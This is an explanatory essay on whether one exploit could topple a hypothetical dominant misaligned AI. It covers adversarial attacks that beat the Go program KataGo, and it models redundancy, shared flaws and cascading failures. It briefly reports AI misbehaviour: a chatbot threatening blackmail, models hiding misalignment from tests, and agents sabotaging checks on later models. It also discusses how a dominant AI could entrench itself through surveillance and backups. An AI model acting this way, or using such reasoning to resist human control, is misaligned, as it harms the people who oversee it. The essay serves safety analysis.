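# Whether a single exploit could decide a contest against a redundant, adaptive AI

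## What does it mean for one exploit to decide a contest with an AI?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals intended by the people responsible for them. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes misalignment as a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. It gives the modest example of an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", which nobody had intended.

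According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the companies building the most capable models still have no clear method for training them to reliably pursue the intended goals. Testing does not solve this, because models are getting better at recognising tests and hiding their misalignment. The paper adds that if a company hands its AI research over to misaligned AI agents, they could sabotage the checks on the next model, which the company could then deploy with too few safeguards. Each misaligned generation would be more capable than the last.

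Misalignment alone does not give an AI power over people. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes alignment from control: people might contain a misaligned system with enough safety measures, although researchers dispute whether any measures would be enough for a very capable one. The question of whether a single exploit could decide a contest arises only if containment has already failed on a very large scale.

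### The dominant AI and its challenger

A dominant AI is a misaligned AI system that holds far more military and economic power than any rival. No such system exists as of December 2026. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on whether advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years, describes such a position in detail. Its "dominant institution" has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce as many loyal AI agents as it needs, and tries to survive and stay in power for as long as possible. The essay leaves open whose values the institution serves, whereas a dominant AI serves values that no human intended.

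The challenger is a weaker actor, usually a later, aligned AI with human allies, that tries to dislodge the dominant AI. For an aligned challenger to exist, someone must have solved alignment, at least well enough for this one system, and built it even though the strongest power had strong reasons to prevent that. (*AGI and Lock-in* includes building a competitor in its short list of things a dominant institution would have to watch for.) The challenger would also have flaws of its own. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that good intentions do not protect an AI that an adversary can trick, and that the adversary could itself be a misaligned AI.

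### Exploits, and what blunts them

An exploit is a way of making a system fail by using a specific flaw in it, without having to match the system's general strength. For example, a thief who knows that one model of bicycle lock opens when he pushes the barrel of a ballpoint pen into the keyhole doesn't need bolt cutters or strong arms.

Many exploits against AI systems work through a blind spot, a class of situations that an otherwise strong AI reliably misjudges. An experienced driver who always underestimates the speed of oncoming motorcycles has a similar weakness. If motorcycles are rare on his roads, he may drive for years without an accident, and his record won't reveal the problem. An occasional slip is much less useful to an attacker, who needs an error that can be predicted. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) observed in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that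 a system can surpass top professionals in the common case and still do worse than an amateur in certain situations. Scientific American quotes David Wu, who developed the Go program KataGo, as saying that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) argued that a system far more intelligent than a Go program could still have a blind spot, and that it might lie in how the system reasons about choices. Casper defines an "Achilles heel" as a weakness that design or training can introduce, that persists over time, and that causes failures in niche situations with little or no harm to ordinary performance.

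One of the paper's examples is a betting game against a predictor that has read the agent's source code. The agent may pick one of two boxes. Beforehand, the predictor works out which box the agent will pick and puts a $1 loss in that box and $3 in the other. An agent that considers only what its choice can cause treats the contents as already fixed. It reasons that at least one box has at least an even chance of holding the $3, so it expects to gain at least $1 on average by playing, but it loses $1 and then plays again. Casper claims only that capable systems can have such weaknesses, not that any particular future system will.

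An attack surface is the set of points where someone can attack a system. For a house, these include the doors, the windows, the letterbox and the neighbour who keeps the spare key. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an attack surface as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out. For a dominant AI, the term has to be broader than is usual in computer security, covering power, supplies and people as well as software, hardware and communications.

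Redundancy, reserves and adaptation can each make an exploit less effective. Redundancy means having spare copies, sites or suppliers that can take over when others fail, like a spare tyre in a car. Reserves are resources that the owner keeps back from daily use. They do not take over for what failed, but they can help repair it, as household savings pay for a mechanic when the car breaks down. Adaptation is a change that makes the same attack work less well next time, such as putting bars on a cellar window after burglars have come in through it.

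Adaptation may be the hardest of these for an attacker to plan around. In the online discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the commenter Gwern argued that an AI that keeps training larger versions of itself would apparently lose most of its old vulnerabilities. It would also keep changing while someone obtained a copy and searched it for flaws.

### Cost, temporary advantage, decision

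An exploit decides a contest with an AI only if it leads to a lasting change in who holds power. An exploit that works may still gain the challenger very little. Some exploits only inflict a loss on the AI. The agent in Casper's betting game loses a dollar each round, but if it owned most of the world's factories, it could keep losing dollars for a very long time. Other exploits give the challenger a temporary advantage. For example, if the dominant AI's surveillance failed for a weekend, the challenger could move equipment unobserved until Monday.

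*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes a similar distinction from the defender's side. The essay is about adversarial robustness, an AI system's ability to withstand inputs or situations that an attacker has designed to make it fail. It counts the problem as solved if nobody can in practice exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe, which it calls a low bar. The problem would still count as solved if attackers could permanently trick the AI into handing over 10% more resources in a trade. They could even divert most of the AI's resources for a while, as long as this caused no permanent harm and they eventually ran out of such exploits.

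None of the tolerable losses on that list would amount to victory for a challenger. The proviso about running out matters because a challenger with an endless supply of temporary advantages might wear the dominant AI down. That would be a war of attrition, which has quite different requirements from winning with a single exploit.

The essay also puts a 20% probability on a solution before AI powerful enough to transform society arrives, 45% on a solution afterwards, and 35% on no solution ever. These are subjective guesses from 2023. If they are roughly right, it is reasonable to imagine a dominant AI that remains open to damaging exploits. They don't measure how often such an exploit would make the AI lose its position, since a system can suffer a catastrophe and still be stronger than everyone else afterwards.

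### Reach, duration and conversion

A decisive exploit has to meet three conditions.

**Reach** means that the exploit hits everything the AI could rebuild from. This is a high bar because, as *AGI and Lock-in* explains, a dominant institution could store copies of the resources, information and agents it needs all over the Earth, so that only a global event would prevent it from rebuilding.

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody imagines one AI destroying another in a single strike. The attacker must first map every backup and restoration point. It must then hit them all at the same moment, using drones, hacked robots or manipulated people to reach the offline ones, and it may have to wait until it can confirm that it would get them all. The writer acknowledges that the scenario is speculative and that hidden or dormant copies might survive even this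 attack. The attacker in the essay is also the more advanced of the two AIs, whereas a challenger would be the weaker side.

A decisive exploit also needs **duration**, meaning that its damage lasts longer than the AI needs to detect and repair it. An exploit that froze every copy of the AI for an hour would have full reach, but the AI would probably be working again afterwards. The political scientist Erik Gartzke made this point about states in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). Shutting down a power grid, closing airports or cutting communications can be tremendously costly, but he expected the victim to fix most such damage quickly and fairly cheaply, and damage that a country soon repairs barely changes the balance of power. The attack also shows the victim where the flaw is. Gartzke calls offensive cyber advantages "use and lose" capabilities, so a challenger whose exploit falls short may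 not get to try it again.

**Conversion** means that the challenger can turn the interval into a lasting change in who holds power. Gartzke compares cyberattacks to the artillery barrages of the First World War, which cleared the enemy's trenches but still needed infantry to break through. He concludes that because cyberattacks must be followed up with other kinds of force, they should mostly benefit states that are already strong and do much less for rising challengers.

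It is hard to say how far this carries over to a dominant AI. Gartzke was writing about countries whose soldiers and engineers are people, and a computer attack doesn't disable those people. A dominant AI's workforce would be software, so an attack on software might disable the agents that would otherwise resist the follow-up, though the challenger would still need the means to carry it out.

An exploit can meet two of the conditions and still fail. Suppose every copy of a dominant AI, backups included, obeys only orders that carry a valid digital signature. The challenger discovers a flaw that makes all the copies reject every signature as a forgery until the next set of keys takes effect, nineteen days later. The AI normally finds and fixes a fault within two days, but fixing this one takes a signed order, which no copy will accept. The exploit therefore has both reach and duration. However,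 the challenger's human allies need two months to gather enough people and machines to take over the power stations and chip factories. Before they are ready, the new keys take effect, the copies resume work, and the AI replaces its signature scheme. The same flaw might have ended the AI's dominance if the allies had been ready from the start, so nobody can tell from the flaw alone whether an exploit is decisive.

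### The hope from Go and the open world

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that beat KataGo, running at superhuman settings, in more than 97% of games. The program wins by luring KataGo into serious blunders, even though it does not play Go well. The hope is that a dominant AI would also have a blind spot, and that a weaker, aligned AI could find it and use it to win.

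There are arguments on both sides about whether this carries over to the open world. The hopeful view is that the world offers far more places to attack. KataGo's opponent can only make legal moves on a board, while a dominant AI would depend on chips, power stations, supply lines, communications and people, any of which might contain the flaw the challenger needs. The opposing view is that the AI would lose much less from an attack on any one of them. KataGo can lose the whole game to one exploit, but an AI that loses a data centre has others, and time to work out what happened and protect them.

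*AGI and Lock-in* firmly sides with the dominant power, but it names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty on this point. It suggests that some hacks might cause worldwide problems if power is sufficiently centralised, but not in a more decentralised world. The two views differ mainly over this possibility. A thousand vulnerabilities are of limited use to a challenger hoping to win with one exploit if each gives access to a different part of the system, but a single one might be enough if it gives access to something that every copy of the AI needs.

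## Why does one blind spot lose a whole game of Go?

KataGo can be far ahead for nearly two hundred moves and still lose because it misjudges a single group of stones. The misjudgment comes from its neural network, but the rules of Go make that one error enough to lose the game. Only some of those rules have counterparts in a conflict between an AI and its rivals.

### Groups, liberties and territory

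Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes its stones off the board. The programmer Bram Cohen explains in *The weakness of AI Go programs* that the opponent can never capture a group that encloses two separate empty areas, called eyes, because one stone can't fill both at once.

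Either player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. In the KataGo experiments, players scored one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surrounded. White received 6.5 extra points for moving second. The player with the higher total wins, by any margin.

Because all the points lie on one board, an area that changes hands counts twice. Suppose Black leads by 40 points when White captures a group that, together with the space it controlled, covers 80 points. Black loses those 80 and White gains them, so Black is now 120 points behind.

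KataGo chooses its moves in two steps. A neural network suggests promising moves from the board position and estimates each side's chance of winning. A search then simulates how the game might continue, using the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Each simulation counts as one visit, and more visits per move let KataGo look further ahead and play better.

### How the ring closes

Wang and colleagues beat KataGo with a program they call the adversary. A Go expert on their team went through one of its wins move by move. The adversary played White against KataGo with 1,600 visits. It opened so badly that before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in KataGo's place would also have had a large advantage.

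On move 20 the adversary started a small square group in one quarter of the board. By ordinary standards such a group is dead, meaning White can't save it and Black can leave it for later. Elsewhere the adversary played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, while KataGo took over the centre. The expert suspected that this helped the adversary later, because KataGo was already so strong in the centre that it left several moves there unanswered.

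At move 74, the adversary began to use its dead stones. Over the next hundred moves or more, it led KataGo to build a group in a closed ring, while White stones gradually surrounded it. KataGo could have saved the ring at any point during this and still won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the right move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 it could no longer save the ring. The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no chance of recovering.

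In games like this one, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move before it.

Rings are rare in ordinary play, and KataGo's network misjudges them. David Wu, KataGo's developer, hypothesizes that information about a group's liberties spreads through the network along the connected stones. In a ring, that information would return to where it started, and the network, unable to distinguish it from new information, would count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe.

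Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the ring shape on its own. They took a position from a real game and swapped the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but changed the score by at most a point and left the best next moves the same. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently. The ring shape evidently affects KataGo's evaluation, whether or not Wu is right about the counting.

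Cohen explains why it is difficult for the search to catch what the network misses. A human can work out how much room each group has left in separate parts of the board and add up the results, since the order of the moves makes no difference. A search doesn't treat the parts as independent, so it has to work through exponentially more cases.

### A weak player with a high win rate

The adversary learned by playing against KataGo, whereas Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. It started as a random network that would have lost every game to the full-strength program, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later they also raised KataGo's visits, up to 131,072 per move. KataGo did not learn from these games, so its flaw remained for as long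 as the adversary needed to practise.

Training the adversary took 14.0% as much computing power as training KataGo. By the time it had used 7.6% as much, it was already winning 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. These figures and the win rates below come from version 4 of the paper, dated July 2023. In an earlier version, an adversary trained against opponents with less search won 77.6% of its games against KataGo with 2,048 visits.

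| KataGo's visits per move | Estimated strength of KataGo | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | About a top-100 European player | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | Well above the best humans | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 10 million | Far above the best humans | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search does help. The Go expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

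However, the adversary also learned to set traps further ahead. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came about 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 when KataGo searched much less. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

Even so, the adversary plays only at novice level. Wang and colleagues let the public play it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games its rank was around 17 kyu. Tony Wang, himself a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another.

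People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without any help from a computer. He is a strong amateur: *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at about sixth dan when he was active, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a program that runs a custom version of KataGo and was then the strongest available on the Go server KGS. (The attack also works on other Go programs, though the adversary itself beats them much less often.)

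The compute used to train the adversary therefore measures the effort of finding this flaw by machine. Once the flaw was known, a person could exploit it with almost no effort. A challenger would care about both steps, and the Go result is much more encouraging about exploiting a flaw than about finding one.

### Should a superhuman player have been safe?

A novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. Game theorists call this relation non-transitive, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) had argued three years before version 4 that such cycles largely disappear at high levels of skill.

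In the spinning-top model of games, height represents a strategy's overall strength, and the width at that height represents how many strategies beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. Players of average skill have styles that beat some equals and lose to others, while at the highest level the better player nearly always wins.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very long circles exist. Suppose each player can send the other *n* bits of information through their moves while either side can still win. The game then contains a circle of at least 2ⁿ strategies, rounded down to a whole number. To construct it, give each strategy a number to encode in its opening moves. Once the two strategies have exchanged numbers, they look up the intended winner in a fixed table and play accordingly. In Go, each player can write the code on one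 half of the board, which allows at least 1,000 bits and therefore a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. These are weak strategies that no human would choose, and they belong in the wide middle.

The narrow upper end has no such proof. Czarnecki and colleagues supported it with experiments on nine games. For most of these, they generated around 1,000 search programs of varying strength and compared their results against one another. The groups of strategies that balanced one another were largest at medium strength and smaller at higher strength. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using data from real play.

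This evidence could easily have missed the cyclic attack. The Go experiment used a 3-by-3 board, whereas Wang and colleagues' adversary builds its rings and wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12. The programs in the sample also searched for good moves or, in some cases, deliberately tried to lose, and none had spent months looking for one opponent's weakness.

The conflict is sharpest with the theory's simplest form, in which strategies fall into layers and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. A circle can then exist only within a layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as a novice. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games aren't so neatly ordered, and mention that human players had found exploits in OpenAI Five, a strong program for the video game Dota 2. Their theory may still be a good guide to games in which everyone is trying to play well.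 But it offers little reassurance against an opponent looking for a flaw, and KataGo, although superhuman, is well short of perfect play.

So skill alone did not protect KataGo. An earlier attack by the same team shows that whether a blind spot loses the whole game depends heavily on the rules.

### One premature pass

In the pass attack, the adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board. The adversary then scatters a few stones in KataGo's area and passes. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes too, and the game ends.

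Two human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them and declare KataGo the winner. The experiment's automatic scoring rule removed stones only if they were certain to die even without further defence by KataGo, so the scattered stones stayed on the board. Most of the empty space in KataGo's area bordered stones of both colours and counted for neither player, while the adversary received full credit for its corner.

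Wang and colleagues examined 250 games between their adversary and KataGo playing without search, and KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After its final move, KataGo's average forecast was a win by 134.5 points, when it was one move from losing by about 86. Training the adversary took only 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. The attack stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 or more visits per move. The team also blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had useful moves, and the adversary lost all 1,600 games against this patched version.

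Gleave and colleagues recount that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit, since it works only under computer rules. The researchers replied that KataGo had trained under these rules more often than under any others and was set to use them. KataGo did misjudge the result under its own rules, but the mistake lost the game only because of how those rules ended play. Cohen notes that online Go sites treat a pass as an offer to agree on which stones are alive, and if the players disagree, they play on. There, after the same mistaken pass in the same position, KataGo could capture the stray stones and win.

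### Which features of the game carry over?

A decisive exploit needs reach, duration and conversion, and Go's rules go a long way towards providing all three.

Go puts everything a player owns on one board, so a single exploit can affect all of it. The ring of stones that the exploit captures is usually so large that losing it outweighs everything else. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* lists ten sample games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, of which the adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points. Pelrine also captured the ring in his one loss to JBXKata005, but the program won because it had enough points elsewhere. Even in Go, a successful exploit can leave the stronger side ahead. A highly centralised dominant AI would resemble KataGo in Pelrine's other 14 games, and a decentralised one would be more like the program that beat him.

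One blind spot can lose a whole game of Go because a single score decides the game. Once the game ends, the winner doesn't have to defend the captured area or persuade anyone to accept the result. Some human institutions work similarly. A founder who misreads a contract and signs away most of her voting shares may lose control of her company the same day, even though its factories and staff are unchanged. Courts would enforce that contract, but a dominant AI is stronger than anyone who might enforce a result against it, so it could ignore a verdict it disliked. The pass attack is therefore a poor model of how a challenger might win, though it clearly shows what a scoring rule can do.

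A Go player also can't hold fifty stones in reserve and place them all at once when a group is in danger. Real powers can hold back soldiers, fuel or computing capacity, and a dominant AI presumably would. Superior strength alone is less useful than a reserve. Pelrine gave JBXKata005 a handicap of nine extra stones, an advantage with which a top human player would win virtually every time, and still beat it. The program had enough strength on the board to save the ring but didn't use it because it failed to detect the danger. A dominant AI with an enormous army could have the same problem for as long as it misjudged where the threat was.

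Nobody may advise KataGo during a game. This matters more than it would for most strong players, because even a near-beginner could have pointed out the saving move. Outside a game, a dominant AI could ask other AI systems or human collaborators to check its judgment. They would be little help if they had the same blind spot, or if the AI were too confident to ask.

The attack keeps working partly because KataGo isn't retrained during a game. The network that misjudges the ring at move 74 still misjudges it at move 189. KataGo's developers could add ring positions to its training only between games, and when they did, new adversaries found ways around the fix. In a real conflict, an AI could learn while the conflict was going on. A very short conflict could still resemble Go in this respect, because an attack that was over in twenty minutes would probably leave a dominant AI no more time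 to retrain than KataGo has between moves.

The rules of Go also help the weaker side, apart from KataGo's mistake. Players take equal turns, so even a weak adversary gets one stone for each of KataGo's. The adversary spends more than a hundred moves building its encirclement in full view, and KataGo can't refuse the game or switch off the adversary's computer. A dominant AI could act many times for each action by its challenger, and might attack the challenger merely for preparing something the AI didn't understand.

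In Go, too, an adversary that loses can start again on an empty board. It gives up most of the board to set its trap, and in the two sample games it lost to KataGo with 4,096 visits, it lost by 155.5 and 231.5 points. A challenger outside Go that gave up as much for one attempt might never be able to make another, so even the 72% win rate against KataGo's strongest setting would mean a 28% chance of losing everything.

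## How much protection does redundancy give?

Redundancy protects a dominant AI very well against attacks that have to succeed separately at each site. It protects much less against an attack that works at every site for the same reason, and adding more sites hardly helps. KataGo had no such protection, since its stones were all on one board and a single neural network evaluated them.

### Votes, copies and resets

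*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that redundancy could help keep an AI-run institution going for millions of years. It considers redundancy at scales from single bits to the whole planet.

Hardware occasionally flips a bit, turning a stored 1 into a 0. A computer can guard against this by keeping several copies of each bit and using the majority value. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in a hundred million. The same method works for calculations if several machines carry out each step and the next step uses the most common answer. To keep the overall chance of error constant, the extra hardware only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a million operations to a trillion doubles the overhead.

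All this assumes that errors are independent. According to the essay, that is fair for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor hitting the computer and affecting every bit at once. Its remedy is to spread copies and recovery resources over the Earth and replace any copy that an accident destroys. The institution could also keep nuclear power or several years of stored energy, in case dust from an asteroid or a supervolcano blocked out the sun. With these precautions, only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy the institution.

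The institution would also need to protect its AI systems from changing in unwanted ways as they learn. It could keep an original version of an AI, start a fresh copy of it for important decisions, and return working systems to a well-tested state as often as necessary. It could ask many systems with slightly different histories to judge the same question, and follow the majority. The essay proposes these measures mainly against gradual drift in values, but a reset would also undo an attacker's tampering with a copy, as long as the stored version was sound.

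A reset can't remove a flaw that the trusted version already had. If someone restored KataGo to its original state before every game, it would still misjudge rings of stones. A vote among a hundred copies of KataGo would be little better, because they would all use the same network.

The essay relies mostly on surveillance to protect against intelligent action. A dominant institution could run more loyal AI agents than there are people, so it could assign one to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware that probably matched a human brain in raw computing power cost about $10 an hour. That would be expensive for a whole population, but the essay predicts that computing will get cheaper and that an AI economy will be very rich. The institution would also protect itself from engineered computer viruses by stopping anyone from making them.

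If the surveillance works, nobody can build a virus that could spread to every site. But a challenger who has such a virus has already evaded the surveillance. The AI's main protection is then redundancy, which works worst against this kind of attack. The essay's uncertainty about cybersecurity in a centralised world matters most in this case.

### Ten sites and a shared flaw

Reliability engineers call a system *k*-out-of-*n* if it works whenever at least *k* of its *n* parts work. An aircraft with four engines that can fly on any two of them is a 2-out-of-4 system.

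Suppose a dominant AI has ten backup sites and can rebuild itself from any three. A challenger attacks all ten at once, and each attack has a 30% chance of disabling its site. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the probability that exactly *i* sites survive is the number of ways to choose *i* sites from ten, multiplied by 0.7 for each survivor and by 0.3 for each disabled site. The AI is lost if two or fewer sites survive.

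| Surviving sites | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3¹⁰ | 0.0006% |
| 1 | 10 × 0.7 × 0.3⁹ | 0.014% |
| 2 | 45 × 0.7² × 0.3⁸ | 0.145% |
| 2 or fewer | Sum of the above | 0.16% |

With a single site, the AI would be lost 30% of the time. With ten, the challenger succeeds only about once in 630 attempts.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten sites share a flaw the challenger can exploit. If they do, the attack disables every site; otherwise, the earlier calculation still applies. The overall probability of losing the AI is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016, or about 5.2%. This is more than thirty times as high as before, and almost all of it comes from the shared flaw.

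In a common-cause failure, many supposedly separate parts fail at once because they share a flaw or a dependency. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* lists things that parts may share, including design, software, location and maintenance staff. A shared dependency can be as small as an encryption key. Baker, Shah and colleagues point out in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* that if an archive encrypts all its copies with the same key, losing the key makes every copy useless.

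Adding sites would do little to protect the AI against a shared flaw. If it had twenty sites instead of ten and still needed any three, independent attacks would destroy it only about once in 26.5 million attempts. But with a 5% chance of a shared flaw, the total risk would fall only from 5.2% to 5.0%. Keeping ten sites and halving the chance of a shared flaw would reduce the risk to 2.7%.

The flaw doesn't have to guarantee success at each site. Suppose it only raises the attack's chance of success per site from 30% to 90%. When the flaw is present, the challenger still destroys the AI 93% of the time, and the overall risk is 4.8%.

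Using different designs helps much more than adding identical sites. Suppose the AI builds five sites to one design and five to an unrelated one, and each design has its own 5% chance of a flaw that would disable all five of its sites. The challenger is more likely to find at least one flaw, but exploiting it leaves five sites standing, and ordinary attacks would have to disable at least three of those. The total risk is about 1.9%, which is lower than with any number of identical sites. However, Rausand and Lundteigen mention that some industries avoid varied designs because they make systems more complex and maintenance mistakes more likely. Variety also works only if the designs are unrelated, and two AI systems that look different may still share flaws.

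### How large is the shared part?

The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, is perhaps the most common way to estimate the effect of common-cause failures. It divides each part's failure rate, λ, into an independent portion and a shared portion:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the fraction of a part's failures that have a common cause. The model assumes that when such a failure happens, every part fails, however many spares there are.

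Rausand and Lundteigen apply this to two identical safety devices, either of which is enough to prevent an accident. Engineers test both at regular intervals, τ, and discover any hidden failures only then. The average probability that neither device would work in an emergency is approximately

[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

The first term covers the case where the two devices fail separately, and the second covers a shared failure that disables both. Suppose each device has about a 2% chance of failing between tests, so λτ is 0.02. If β is zero, the probability that neither works is about 0.013%. If β is 5%, that probability rises to about 0.062%, and the shared term accounts for four-fifths of the total.

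As devices get better, the shared term makes up more of the total risk. If λτ falls to a tenth, the first term shrinks a hundredfold because it depends on the square of λτ, while the second shrinks only tenfold. So if a dominant AI made each of its sites extremely secure, almost all its remaining risk might come from whatever the sites had in common.

IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values of β between 0.5% and 5% for the controllers in safety systems, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for equipment such as valves. β is higher in the ten-site example, at about 15%, because the shared flaw accounts for 5 of the 33.5 percentage points in each site's overall chance of being disabled. If β were 5% and the overall chance of losing each site were 30%, the AI would be lost about 1.6% of the time, which is still ten times the figure for independent failures.

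Industrial values probably understate the problem for a dominant AI because they describe equipment that fails by accident. A challenger would look for flaws that many sites share and ignore the far more numerous flaws that affect only one.

Even accidents are less independent than simple calculations assume. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, by Ford, Labelle and colleagues, examines a year of failures in Google's storage clusters, each of which had between 1,000 and 7,000 machines. About 37% of failures were part of a burst, in which at least two machines failed, each within two minutes of the one before. If the failures had been unrelated, only about 8% would have fallen into bursts. Most of the large bursts involved machines in the same rack or group of racks. Copies in distant buildings would have escaped many of these failures, which supports part of the case in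 *AGI and Lock-in*, but distance would not protect copies from a flaw in software that they all ran.

Baker and colleagues calculated how much correlated faults raise the risk of losing data stored in two copies. If the owner checks the copies three times a year and faults are independent, the chance of losing the data within 50 years is 0.8%. If one fault makes a second ten times as likely until the first is repaired, the chance rises to 7.8%.

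In their formula, each extra copy multiplies the expected time until the data are lost by α × M / R, where M is the average time between faults, R is the repair time, and α measures independence, with 1 meaning complete independence. With their figures for one model of disk, M / R is about 4.2 million, so a completely independent extra copy multiplies the expected time by that amount. In their most strongly correlated case, an extra copy multiplies it by only ten.

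A copy is also less useful if nobody checks that it still works. In the same two-copy example, skipping regular checks raises the 50-year risk from 0.8% to 79%, because hidden damage accumulates until it is too late to repair. A backup disk in a sealed vault is hard to hack but also hard to inspect, and Baker and colleagues warn that damage from an attack on such a copy may persist longer. Frequent inspections would find the damage sooner, but would give more people or machines access to the vault.

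### Hubs and cascades

The ten sites above stand alone, whereas real data centres need electricity, communications and spare parts from elsewhere. Whether they keep working after an attack depends partly on how these connections are arranged.

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási simulated removing points, or nodes, from different networks, either at random or starting with those that had the most links. They were especially interested in scale-free networks, in which most nodes have only a few links and a few hubs have a great many. Airline routes are a familiar example, since most airports serve a handful of destinations but a few serve hundreds.

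In a scale-free network of 10,000 nodes, removing a random 5% did not change the average number of steps between the remaining nodes. Random removal mostly hits minor nodes, which few routes pass through. Removing the best-connected 5% instead doubled the average.

The same contrast appeared in a map of the Internet from that time, which showed 6,209 separately run networks. Removing 2.5% of them at random had no effect on the average distance between networks, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The map broke apart after the removal of the best-connected 3% or so, fewer than 200 networks. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke apart after losing the 6.7% with the most outgoing links.

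A network's long record of surviving accidents is therefore poor evidence of how well it would survive a deliberate attack. A dominant AI might keep running through thousands of random breakdowns and still depend on a few dozen switching centres. But it would presumably know where its hubs were, and could guard them or, with extra resources, build a network with more evenly spread connections. The simulations also didn't allow for rerouting traffic or making repairs between removals. They show how vulnerable a network's layout is to losing its hubs, but an attacker would still have to reach those hubs.

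Damage can also spread when two networks depend on each other. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled this with two networks in which every node depends on one partner in the other network. When a node fails, its partner fails too. This may cut other nodes off from the main part of their network, and in the model those nodes also count as failed. Their partners then fail, and the damage passes back and forth until no more nodes are cut off.

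*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the process with a simulation on a map of Italy's power and communication networks, which were involved in the September 2003 blackout. One power station fails, and four communication servers lose their electricity. Three more servers lose contact with the main network. The power stations that depend on these servers then shut down, which cuts other stations off from the grid. The failure of one station eventually blacks out more than half of the system.

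For networks with randomly placed links, the researchers could calculate the breaking point exactly. If the nodes have *k* links on average, a single network breaks up when the fraction of surviving nodes drops below 1/*k*, and two interdependent networks break up when it drops below 2.4554/*k*. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes at random before breaking up, but the interdependent pair can lose only about 39%.

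The pair also collapses more abruptly than a single network. As a single network loses nodes, its connected part shrinks gradually towards nothing. At the pair's breaking point, about 31% of all nodes are still working together, and a little more damage reduces this to zero. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same contrast. In the simulations of Havlin and colleagues, the size of the working part could stay almost level for many steps of the cascade before suddenly falling. An AI that judged the danger by how much was still working could therefore underestimate it just before the collapse.

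Hubs protect interdependent networks less than they protect a single network. Buldyrev and colleagues explain that a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. Random damage is quite likely to cut off that node, and the hub then fails too.

Still, 39% is a large share of infrastructure, and a challenger would probably need a common flaw to disable that much at once. In the models, every node also depends completely on its partner. Emergency generators weaken this dependence because they can keep a server running when the local power station fails. Havlin and colleagues report an abrupt collapse when 80% of nodes depended on the other network, and a gradual decline when only 10% did. A dominant AI could make cascades much less dangerous by giving each site its own power supply, at least while the fuel lasted.

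### A surviving copy and a surviving power

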